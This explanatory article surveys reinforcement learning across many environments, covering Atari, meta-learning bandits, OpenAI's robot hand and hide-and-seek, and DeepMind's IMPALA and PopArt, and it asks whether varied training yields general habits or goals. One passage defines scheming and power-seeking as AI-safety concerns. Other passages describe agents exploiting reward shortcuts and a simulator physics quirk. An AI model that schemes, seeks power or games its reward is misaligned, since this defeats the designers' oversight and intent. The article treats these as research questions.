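# Reinforcement learning across many environments before language-model agents, and the general behaviours it produced

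## What it means to train one agent on many environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, distinguishes it from other kinds of learning by the agent's constant interaction with an environment that responds to it. For much of the 2010s, researchers trained each agent on a single game. Between 2016 and 2025, several groups trained single agents on many levels, games or generated tasks. The best-known cases are DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks in a three-dimensional simulator; Procgen, a suite of sixteen games from the AI company OpenAI; and XLand, Gato and SIMA, three projects of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their results prompted a continuing debate in AI safety about whether varied training gives an agent only more skills, or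 also general habits, such as trying things out and carrying on after failure, and perhaps general goals.

### The vocabulary, with Breakout as the example

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. Each broken brick adds to the score, and the game ends after the player misses the ball a few times. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks on Breakout and six other Atari games from the screen image and the score alone (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

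The game program is the environment, a simulated world with rules. A task is a goal for the agent in that world, here a high score, and a level is one generated layout of the world. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into its next action, or into probabilities over the possible actions. In Breakout, the agent uses the last four frames of the screen to choose whether to move the paddle left, move it right or keep it still. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, which Mnih and colleagues set to the change in the score. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game from the first ball to the last.

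What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … , up to the end of the episode.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a brick broken now is worth 1 and a brick broken a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37. An agent trained to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards, learns to guard the bottom of the screen even though missing the ball carries no penalty of its own, because a miss brings the end of the game closer and bricks still unbroken by then add nothing to the return.

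Training from scratch means that the network starts with random weights and no knowledge of balls, paddles or bricks. The network trained by Mnih and colleagues estimated the return that would follow each possible action. The agent acted entirely at random at first. Over the first million of the ten million training frames, the share of random actions fell to one in ten, and the agent otherwise chose the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the training procedure compared earlier estimates with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next moment, and adjusted the weights to shrink the difference.

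### One game at a time

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning method and settings for all seven games, but trained a separate network for each. The trained networks beat an expert human player on three of the games, Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Plaat's textbook on reinforcement learning in games, *Learning to Play* (2026), points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well. AlphaZero, a much more powerful system, beat the champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it also had to be trained from scratch for each game. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives this limitation as the reason for building XLand.

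Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the standard benchmarks, including Atari, score a policy on exactly the environment it trained on. The scores therefore did not show how narrow the agents were.

An agent trained on one version of a game can fail when only the picture changes. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on Breakout until it averaged 302 points, then altered only the game's appearance. The agent scored 3 with a plain rectangle added to the background, 2 with green lines, and 0 with diagonal stripes or a small moving square. They then tried the usual remedy, which is to continue training the agent on the altered game. At best this took as long as training a new network from random weights, and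 on some variants it was slower.

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary Breakout, then moved the paddle up a few pixels. The agent averaged less than one point on the altered game. They did not report its score on the ordinary game, which weakens the evidence because the size of the drop is unknown.

Low scores on a changed game could mean that the change made the game harder. To address this, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made the games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. In one variant of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one of fifteen Atari games and then played a modified version of it, and their scores rose on thirteen of the games. The agents' scores mostly dropped. Among the agents that learned straight from the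 screen image, even the most robust type lost more than half its score on ten games. Agents that first pick out the objects on the screen did better, and one such design lost less than 30% on nine games, though most changes to the gameplay still lowered these agents' scores substantially. These results rule out added difficulty as the explanation for most of the drops. However, the team picked the fifteen changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures do not estimate how an agent would cope with an arbitrary change.

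Pong, a simple table-tennis game, shows the mechanism. The program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so an agent can track the ball almost as well by watching the opponent. Agents trained on Pong came to rely on this shortcut. It stopped working when Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent while the ball was travelling towards the agent, a change that should matter little to an agent that watches the ball. Training could not have prevented this, because it depends only on the return, which in ordinary Pong is almost the same whether a policy tracks the ball or the opponent.

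### Four kinds of breadth

Varied training is meant to break such coincidences. An agent that trains against many opponents, some of them badly placed, loses points if it relies on the opponent's position to choose its moves. But researchers have used "diversity" to mean variation in quite different things, and each kind of variation removes different shortcuts.

The narrowest kind of variety is in the levels of one game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Procgen suite, in which a program generates new layouts, artwork and starting positions while the rules and aim of each game stay the same. Without such variety, an agent can score well by memorizing. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like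 game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. In Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalization gap, the difference between their scores on training levels and on held-out levels.

Training one agent on different games is a larger step, since rules, controls, graphics and scoring all change at once. It requires one set of weights that plays every game. The 2013 Atari work does not qualify, because it trained a separate network for each of its seven games.

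A third option is to keep the world and its physics the same and vary the agent's task. In XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built in 2021, a program generates millions of goals, such as being near a purple cube, and the agent receives its goal as text. The agent cannot succeed by always seeking the same kind of object, because an object that earned reward in one episode may earn none in the next.

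Finally, the other players can vary. An opponent who hides well poses a different problem from one who hides badly, even in the same room and under the same rules. Kirk and colleagues note that one could treat co-players mathematically as part of the environment, but that researchers study them with different methods, and they leave most of that work out of their survey. XLand combines several kinds of variation. DeepMind uses "task" there to mean the game, world and co-players together, which is broader than the usual sense of a goal within an environment.

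Training on more environments can also change which kind of policy scores best. Suppose Breakout has two versions that look identical, but the controls are reversed in one of them. A policy that assumes normal controls scores 100 in the normal version and 0 in the other, an average of 50. A policy that first nudges the paddle to see which way it moves loses a little time and scores 95 in both. Skipping the check is therefore best for an agent trained only on the normal version, but checking is best for an agent trained on both.

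If a coloured border marks the reversed version, a policy that reads the border can score 100 in each version, and the check is again a waste of time. So variety favours testing which version it is only when the agent cannot see this at the start and an action can reveal it. The agent also needs some memory of what the nudge revealed. Kirk and colleagues make the related point that a policy that takes in the whole history of an episode, not just the current state, can adapt while it plays.

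### Three claims that are easy to run together

Reports on broadly trained agents tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that an agent scores well on new tasks, that it uses a general heuristic, and that it has a general goal.

The claim about scores is the easiest to check. Researchers hold some tasks out of training and record the agent's zero-shot score, meaning its score on the first attempt with no further training. This score does not show how the agent solved the tasks, and it depends heavily on how new they are. Kirk and colleagues distinguish tests drawn from the same source as the training levels, such as new levels from the same generator, from tests drawn from elsewhere. The first kind is easier, and success on it does not guarantee success on the second.

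A heuristic is a way of acting that helps on many tasks but is the best policy for none of them. For example, nudging the paddle in the two-version Breakout scores 95 where a specialist would score 100. You cannot tell from a table of scores whether an agent uses a heuristic, because that depends on the pattern of its behaviour across tasks. DeepMind reported that its XLand agents showed "general, heuristic behaviours such as experimentation", based on researchers' observations of particular episodes rather than the held-out scores in the same announcement. DeepMind cautioned that the behaviours often looked accidental, though they occurred consistently.

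The claim about goals is the hardest to establish, partly because the standard vocabulary seems to assume it. In textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That describes the problem the designers set, but the trained network may pursue something else. The Pong agents' reward depended on returning the ball, but they followed the opponent's paddle. Even the reward is often only a rough copy of what the designers had in mind. Blüml and colleagues give the example of the game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey but can also earn points by punching monkeys, and trained agents put the punching ahead of the rescue.

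An agent can follow many goals without having a general goal. An XLand agent that walks to a purple cube in one episode and hides from an opponent in the next is following its text instructions each time. A general goal would be one the agent pursues in every task regardless of those instructions, such as getting reward or controlling the objects in the room.

The question matters because of two worries in AI safety. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or options because they help with many goals, and scheming means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An agent that has only learned to play Breakout is unlikely to do either. An agent would be more likely to do so if varied training had taught it to pursue aims beyond the task at hand, so people who worry about scheming want to know whether training on many environments produces such agents.

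### Testing for experimentation and persistence

Experimentation means acting to find out what works and then using what was found. For broadly trained agents, the question is whether the finished policy, with its weights fixed, does this within an episode. Exploration during training is different, though easily confused with it. In the Atari work of Mnih and colleagues, for example, the programmers made the agents press random buttons, and the training procedure did the learning over millions of frames.

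Breakout with controls that are secretly reversed in some games can test whether an agent gathers information and uses it. The tester first checks whether the agent nudges the paddle early on when the version is unknown, but not when a coloured border reveals it. An agent that nudges the paddle equally in both conditions is only following a habit. The tester then reverses the controls behind the same opening screen and checks whether the rest of the agent's play changes to match. If the agent nudges the paddle and then plays as though the controls were normal, it has learned nothing from the nudge.

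By this standard, footage of an agent moving objects around until it gets its reward is suggestive at best. DeepMind described the XLand agents in roughly this way, but an agent that moved objects at random and stopped once it recognized success would look much the same. That agent would use information to decide when to stop, but it would not choose its actions to gain information.

Persistence means continuing to try different approaches after failure. One of Kansky and colleagues' Breakout variants has a wall across the middle of the screen, so the player has to aim around it to hit the bricks. A persistent agent would try different angles instead of repeatedly sending the ball into the wall in the same way, and the tester can count how many angles it tries before it succeeds or gives up.

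The test should also check whether the agent gives up when success is impossible. If the wall reaches from edge to edge, no shot can succeed, and an agent that keeps firing is following a fixed habit rather than persisting. Ordinary games rarely reveal this, because continuing carries no penalty and the agent has nothing better to do. The tester has to supply a reason to stop, perhaps a small penalty for each step or an exit that gives a modest, certain reward. The solvable and impossible versions should also look alike at first, for instance with the gap in the wall out of sight, so that the agent can tell them apart only by trying. A persistent agent would then make several different attempts in both versions and leave only the impossible one. An agent that left both immediately would have found only the exit reward.

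## 2016 to 2019: agents that learn within an episode, and hide-and-seek

The Atari agents of Mnih and colleagues had almost no memory, so they could not experiment within an episode. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) described almost the same method for training agents that can. In this form of meta-reinforcement learning, an agent with memory trains on many tasks and learns how to learn within an episode while its weights stay fixed.

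### Two slot machines that look the same

Both groups began with the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine. At each step the agent pulls one of several arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, which the agent does not know, and otherwise gives nothing.

Two machines look identical, but on machine L the left arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the right arm pays 1 with probability 0.1, while on machine R the probabilities are swapped. An episode is 100 pulls on one machine. An agent that trains only on L learns to pull left every time, which earns an average of 90 per episode on L but 10 on R.

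Now suppose that each training episode uses L or R with equal chance. Always pulling the same arm, left or right, averages 50. A policy with memory can pull left three times, stay with left if it paid at least twice, and otherwise switch to right for the other 97 pulls. This policy picks the better arm in 97% of episodes and earns about 88 on L and 85 on R. On L alone it does slightly worse than always pulling left, because it occasionally switches to right by mistake. As with the two versions of Breakout, sampling before committing helps only an agent that trains on both.

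### How the training works

The agent in both papers is a recurrent neural network. Besides its weights, it has a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each step the network receives the latest observation, its last action and the reward that followed, updates the hidden state, and outputs probabilities for the next action.

Training draws a task M at random from a collection ρ and starts the agent on it with a blank memory. Duan and colleagues let the agent play several episodes in a row on the same task and carried the memory over from one episode to the next. When the task changed, they wiped it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the weights θ to maximize

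J(θ) = E over M drawn from ρ of [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the sum runs over all the episodes on M, not just one. A reward forgone in the first episode can therefore pay for itself in the second, if it bought useful information. Nothing in the formula mentions exploration. As the review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, the need to explore quickly is implicit in maximizing reward over several episodes.

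If training reached the true optimum, the network would act like the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best possible use of each result given how common each task is, according to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Real training can fall short of this. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent of Duan and colleagues collected an average total reward of 439, compared with 250 for random pulling and 464 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed rule that is provably optimal for a closely related problem. The same network matched the Gittins index when the team trained it to copy that rule's choices, so the shortfall came from the training, not the network's size. On shorter problems the agent did as well as the hand-designed rules or slightly better.

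Another test used mazes, where the agent saw only the view in front of it. It had two episodes to find a target that stayed in the same place. On new mazes it took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly.

### Paying for information

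Wang and colleagues froze the weights after training and tested the agent on bandit problems it had not seen in training. On two-armed bandits with independent arms, it beat two standard hand-designed methods but did worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance. The network therefore depended on the rewards it received during the episode, which is consistent with learning from them.

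Machines L and R do not quite test whether an agent experiments, though, because a payout on the left arm and a blank on the right arm are equally good evidence for L. Every pull is informative, so the agent can pull whichever arm looks better so far. To separate gathering information from collecting reward, the team built a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. Episodes lasted five pulls.

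Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for an arm chosen at random from the other ten, but it reveals which arm pays 5. The agent can then pull that arm four times, for a total of about 20.5. Trying a new arm each time until the 5 turns up earns about 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm for the rest of the episode. It experimented, giving up reward on the first pull to get information that it then used. But the informative arm was the same in every episode, so the first pull could be a fixed habit stored in the weights. Only the later pulls had to depend on what the agent had just found out.

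Agents that trained on varied bandits learned to learn quickly, but sometimes only within the family of bandits they had trained on. On machines with unrelated arms, agents trained on machines like L and R, where the two arms' probabilities always sum to one, did worse than agents trained on machines with unrelated arms.

In one task, the agent chose repeatedly between two photographs, one worth +1 and the other −1. On photographs it had not seen in training, a successful agent chose correctly from its second choice onwards, whichever photograph it had tried first. Only 43% of training runs produced such an agent, even with the best design and settings.

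DeepMind applied the same recipe on a much larger scale in 2023, with XLand agents that adapt over repeated trials.

### A robot hand that adapts to its own physics

The bandit agents had a clear problem to solve in each episode. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI kept the task the same and varied the physics. They trained a recurrent network entirely in simulation to turn a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. A standard solving program worked out the sequence of turns, so the network only had to learn how to carry them out.

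No simulator matches a real hand exactly. Researchers usually compensate by randomizing properties such as friction, gravity and the size of the cube, hoping that the real values fall within the simulated ranges. They normally choose these ranges manually, but the OpenAI team used an automatic curriculum, which chooses training tasks according to what the agent can currently do.

Every range starts as a single value, which the team calibrated on the real robot. From time to time the procedure sets one property to an edge of its range, draws the others at random and records how many goals the agent reaches. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves back in. Gravity, which is about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth, eventually varied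 between 6 and 14.

The cleanest test of breadth used an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. Two policies trained for the same time with the same settings, one with hand-chosen ranges and one with automatic ranges that had grown wider. On the real hand, the first averaged 2.7 targets out of a possible 50 and the second averaged 13.3. Each had only ten attempts, but the gap is large. On the cube, the best policy, which had trained for months, completed a full scramble in two of ten attempts and got at least halfway in six. A full scramble is as hard as solving the cube. In these attempts, sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the scramble.

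The evidence that the hand adapted during an episode comes from simulation. In 10,000 simulated attempts, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later flips about 4. Akkaya and colleagues averaged only over attempts that reached all 50 flips, so the speed-up does not come from attempts in difficult settings failing early and leaving the average. When they wiped the network's memory partway through and changed nothing else, the next flip was slower, but the speed then recovered. The slowdown was smaller than at the start, so some of the initial slowness probably came from the cube's awkward starting position. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

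They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were near chance at the start and more than 80% correct within seconds, although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size. For block policies, accuracy rose from 68% to 83% with wider training ranges. But some of those policies were snapshots of a single run, so the ones with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

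These results show learning within an episode, but of a limited kind. By "meta-learning" the team meant learning the physics of the current environment, which a policy does just by handling the cube. None of the tests checked whether the policy ever made a movement to gain information.

The only evidence of persistence is observational. The researchers often saw the real robot hand get stuck on a turn, shift its grip and try another way, and it usually succeeded in the end. They did not count these attempts or test whether the hand would stop attempting an impossible turn.

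### Hide-and-seek

In hide-and-seek, much of the variety comes from the other players. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, also at OpenAI, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each arena had two ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

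The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. The only other reward signal was a penalty for going far outside the arena, so agents received nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Within another 10 million episodes, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built.

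The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But after 380 million total episodes, the seekers started to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, and the box it was holding moved with it. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before building.

The standard set-up needed 132 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps away. It computed each update of the weights from 64,000 short stretches of play. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more episodes, but with 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged.

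The agents made these discoveries over hundreds of millions of episodes, as training changed their weights. A seeker that fetches a ramp is using a skill it already has, whereas the bandit agents of Wang and colleagues learned something new in each episode. Hide-and-seek is therefore evidence that competition can produce elaborate skills, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would experiment in an unfamiliar situation.

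Baker and colleagues tested whether the skills transferred by training the agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with networks trained from scratch and with agents first trained alone with a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished slightly ahead on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight.

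The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is close to what the hiders had been doing all along. The hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as new networks but took slightly longer. The researchers guess that further training could reuse what the agents had learned to perceive, but not their skills, which were too closely tied to the original game. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before they used any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages.

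### Breadth or competition?

Competition drove the sequence, because each new strategy gave the other team a new problem. Baker and colleagues tested whether the variety of arenas also mattered by keeping the competition and reducing the randomness.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
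| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Competition alone did not take the agents through all six stages. In the last arena, where every episode started from the same layout, they stopped progressing after two. The table does not isolate the effect of variety, though, because the big drops come when the walls are removed, which also takes away material for building shelters. Results from a simpler arena suggest that variety matters less. That arena had one room in a fixed place, and only the positions of its doors changed between episodes, yet the agents still went from chasing to building shelters, using ramps and defending against ramps.

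The two explanations also overlap, since opponents that keep improving are a form of breadth. Changing the rules changed what the agents learned. In one variant the seekers earned reward only by collecting food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move and wall them in with boxes, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

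Baker and colleagues did not train hiders in the full range of arenas against seekers that never improve, which would have measured the effect of varied arenas by themselves. The closest comparison they made was with agents that trained alone on the exploration bonus. Those agents moved boxes a good deal when the bonus depended only on where the boxes were, and much less when it depended on everything they could observe. But their reward differed from the hiders', so the comparison does not show how much a hider would have learned from varied arenas by themselves.

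## 2018: one network for thirty tasks in DeepMind Lab

Hide-and-seek varied the arenas and opponents within one game. A year earlier, in *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained one network on thirty tasks at once and compared it with thirty networks that each learned a single task. They called the set of tasks DMLab-30 and the training system IMPALA.

### Thirty tasks, one set of controls

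The tasks run in DeepMind Lab, a simulator that uses the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena. In every task the agent sees a first-person image 96 pixels wide and 72 high. It has nine actions: moving forwards, backwards, left or right, turning left or right, turning either way while moving forwards, and firing. DeepMind notes in its description of the suite that a single agent can act in all thirty tasks because the images and controls have the same format throughout.

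In eight of the thirty tasks, the agent explores mazes to find goals or objects, and in four it plays laser tag against programmed opponents. Four tasks give it instructions or questions in words. Four take place in Psychlab, a simulated psychology laboratory where the agent looks at pictures on a screen and answers by turning its view. The rest include foraging in natural-looking terrain, opening doors with keys, and following paths where a wrong step cannot be undone.

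The network receives no label for the task. It has to work out what to do from the images, the text in the language tasks, and any rewards that arrive early in the episode.

### How IMPALA trains the network

Learning even one such task could take a billion frames, so learning thirty at once required a faster system. IMPALA divides the work between many actors, which play, and a learner, which updates the network's weights. Each task gets the same number of actors. An actor copies the learner's current weights, plays 100 steps, and sends the learner a record of its observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability its policy gave each chosen action. The learner trains on batches of these records while the actors keep playing.

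This is fast, but it creates policy lag, meaning that the learner's policy has been updated several times by the time a record arrives. Suppose an actor fired with probability 0.5 in some situation, and the learner's newer policy would fire there with probability 0.1. Records from that situation then contain five times as much firing as the newer policy would produce. Without a correction for this, the learner's estimate of how good its own policy is would be wrong.

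The correction, V-trace, gives such actions less weight. The learner keeps an estimate V(x) of the return that will follow from situation x. For a situation xₛ in a record of n steps, it computes a better estimate vₛ:

vₛ = V(xₛ) + Σ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛcₛ₊₁ … cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [ rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) ], summed over t from s to s + n − 1.

The term in square brackets is the prediction error at step t, which is how much better or worse the step turned out than V implied. The weights ρ and c both equal min(1, π/μ), where μ is the probability the actor gave the action and π is the probability the learner's policy gives it now. In the firing example the ratio is 0.2, so the error at that step counts for a fifth as much as it otherwise would. Later errors are also scaled down to a fifth or less, because each is multiplied by the c weights of the steps before it.

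If the learner's policy now gave firing a probability of 0.8, the ratio would be 1.6, and the formula would reduce it to 1. Without this cap, a run of ratios above 1 could multiply into a huge weight and make learning erratic. The cap adds some bias, because the estimates are then for a policy somewhere between the actor's and the learner's. When the two policies are the same, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary discounted sum of rewards over n steps, plus the estimate for the situation at the end.

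The learner moves V(xₛ) towards vₛ. It also makes the action at step s more probable if rₛ + γvₛ₊₁ is higher than V(xₛ), and less probable if it is lower, again weighting this change by ρₛ.

Espeholt and colleagues tested the V-trace correction on five tasks, with a separate agent for each. With V-trace, the average score was 229 in a maze task and 31 in a laser-tag task, compared with 95 and 5 with no correction. Gains on the other three tasks ranged from small to large.

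### One network against thirty experts

Raw scores on different tasks are not comparable, so the team converted each to a human-normalized score. If random play scores r, a human scores h and the agent scores s, the agent's normalized score is (s − r)/(h − r). Random play therefore gets 0% and a human 100%. The team capped each task at 100% and averaged over the thirty tasks. Here is the calculation for three invented tasks:

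| Task | Random play | Human | Agent | Normalized | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Language | 10 | 110 | 210 | 200% | 100% |
| Laser tag | 5 | 25 | 7 | 10% | 10% |

The agent's mean capped score is 53%. Without the cap the mean would be 87%, and a score far above human level on one task would offset the agent's weak scores at laser tag.

On DMLab-30 the single network scored 49.4% and the thirty experts averaged 44.5%. The comparison slightly favours the single network because it used population-based training, which trained 24 copies of the agent side by side, replaced weaker copies with stronger ones, and varied settings such as the learning rate during training. Without this procedure, the single network scored 46.5%, two points ahead of the experts. The experts also shared one group of settings chosen across all thirty tasks, and tuning each expert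 separately might have closed the gap.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of task. Grouping the published task scores gives these averages:

| Kind of task | Number | Thirty experts | One network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 58% | 82% |
| Exploring mazes | 8 | 56% | 72% |
| Irreversible paths | 2 | 25% | 38% |
| Laser tag | 4 | 15% | 19% |
| Rooms and puzzles | 5 | 41% | 39% |
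| Psychlab | 4 | 20% | 19% |
| Natural terrain | 3 | 86% | 50% |

Positive transfer means that training on some tasks improves performance on others. Espeholt and colleagues cite the language and laser-tag tasks as examples. On three of the four laser-tag tasks, the experts scored about as well as random play, while the single network learned to score at least a little. On the fourth, a small arena with three opponents, the expert did well and beat the single network. The single network may have learned to aim in the small arena, where opponents are easy to find, and used the skill in the harder ones. The team did not train a network on the laser-tag tasks alone, which would have tested this.

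Sharing a network did not help everywhere. It hurt performance considerably on natural terrain, and much more on Atari, where the team trained one network on 57 games. That network scored 36 on Breakout, against 787 for a network of similar design trained only on that game. The thirty DeepMind Lab tasks share a viewpoint, a way of moving and often a vocabulary, whereas Atari games look different and work by different rules.

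### Why large returns dominate, and PopArt

Part of the difficulty on Atari came from differences in the scale of scores between games. The learner's updates grow in proportion to its prediction errors, so tasks with large returns change the shared weights more than tasks with small ones. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), Hessel, Soyer and colleagues found that average returns during training exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. The usual remedy is to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes the agent's objective, because a reward of 1,000 then counts the same as a reward of 1. Games with frequent rewards also still produce larger returns.

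PopArt instead keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of the returns in each task. For each task the network outputs a normalized value n, and its estimate of the return is σn + m. The learner divides every error by that task's σ. Suppose returns have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500 in one task, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.5 in another. If the network's estimate equals the mean, a return 10% above it gives an error of 200 in the first task and 1 in the second, so without scaling the first would change the weights 200 times as much. After division by σ, both errors are 0.4.

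The mean and standard deviation keep changing as the agent improves, which creates a new problem. Say the first game's output is n = 0.4 in some situation, an estimate of 500 × 0.4 + 2,000 = 2,200. If m then rises to 2,400 and σ to 800, the same output would mean 2,720, although the agent has learned nothing new about that situation. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer of the network whenever the statistics change. With w and b as that layer's weights and bias,

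w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + m − m′)/σ′.

The output becomes −0.25, and 800 × (−0.25) + 2,400 is still 2,200. Only the value estimates use the task's identity, and only during training, so the trained policy plays without a task label.

On Atari, PopArt raised the single network's median human-normalized score from 59.7% to 110.7%. Without reward clipping, it raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%. A median above 100% means that the network beat the human reference score on more than half of the games. Hessel and colleagues also trained a network with a separate value output for each game but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than the original network, so the gain came from the rescaling rather than the extra outputs.

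On DMLab-30, the researchers gave the agent more actions, including looking up and down, because some tasks were impossible with the original nine. This improved baseline scored 60.6% on the training tasks, and adding PopArt raised the score to 73.5%. The agent with PopArt scored higher in all three repetitions of the experiment. DeepMind later used PopArt in training the XLand agents.

The tasks also supply unequal amounts of play. Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Factory*, trained agents on DMLab-30 with a single computer and pointed out that IMPALA gives each task equal computing power rather than equal experience. If the simulator draws a plain maze twice as fast as a landscape, the maze supplies twice as many steps, and the shared network trains more on mazes. They consider this a somewhat unfair advantage for fast tasks and ask researchers to state which of the two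 they equalize. They equalized computing power, as IMPALA did, to keep the scores comparable and did not report results with equal experience, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may have contributed to the single network's poor results on natural terrain, but none of these experiments tests that.

### Mostly the training tasks

These scores almost entirely measure performance on tasks that the network had trained on. The maps were often new, however, because DeepMind Lab can generate them while an agent trains (DeepMind, 2016). A good score on a task with generated maps shows that the agent can handle unfamiliar maps from the same generator.

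Only two of the thirty tasks had separate held-out versions. For PopArt, testing on these instead of the training versions lowered the average over all thirty tasks from 73.5% to 72.8%. If the other 28 scores stayed the same, the two tasks lost about 10 points each on average. For the baseline without PopArt, the same calculation gives about 33 points each. In the original IMPALA experiment, the experts beat the single network on both held-out versions. Two tasks are too few to settle whether breadth helped or hurt generalization, but these results show no sign that it helped.

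Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, ran a more careful test with agents based on IMPALA. They built 13 memory tasks, each with a small and a large version for training. In one task, the agent sees the blocks in one room, is delayed in a corridor, and then compares them with the blocks in a second room. The delay was 0 or 10 seconds in training. One held-out version used a delay of 5 seconds, within the training range, and the other used 15 seconds, beyond it. Both also changed the colours of the blocks.

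| Average human-normalized score | Training versions | Held-out, between | Held-out, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network alone | 73.0% | 40.2% | 35.6% |
| With an added memory store and prediction training | 92.9% | 56.2% | 52.6% |

The stronger agent had a searchable memory of past moments and was also trained to predict what it would see next. It did better on held-out versions, but its generalization gap was slightly larger. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the agents were tested outside the training versions, even at an intermediate size, which suggests that unfamiliar colours and pictures caused much of it. The experiment cannot confirm this, because size and appearance changed together. Faulkner and colleagues also used the peak training score, which exaggerates the gap somewhat.

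The drop in score on held-out versions varied widely by task. When the agent had to remember which direction went with each picture, the stronger agent scored 74.3 out of 75 on the hardest held-out version, which used pictures it had never seen. When it had to remember a digit and then where that digit had appeared, the plain recurrent network fell from 37 out of 50 in training to 25 and then 18 on the held-out versions. The team chose settings for each task and apparently trained a separate agent for each, so the study shows how well this kind of agent generalizes but cannot show what training on many tasks adds.

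### Shared skills and untested habits

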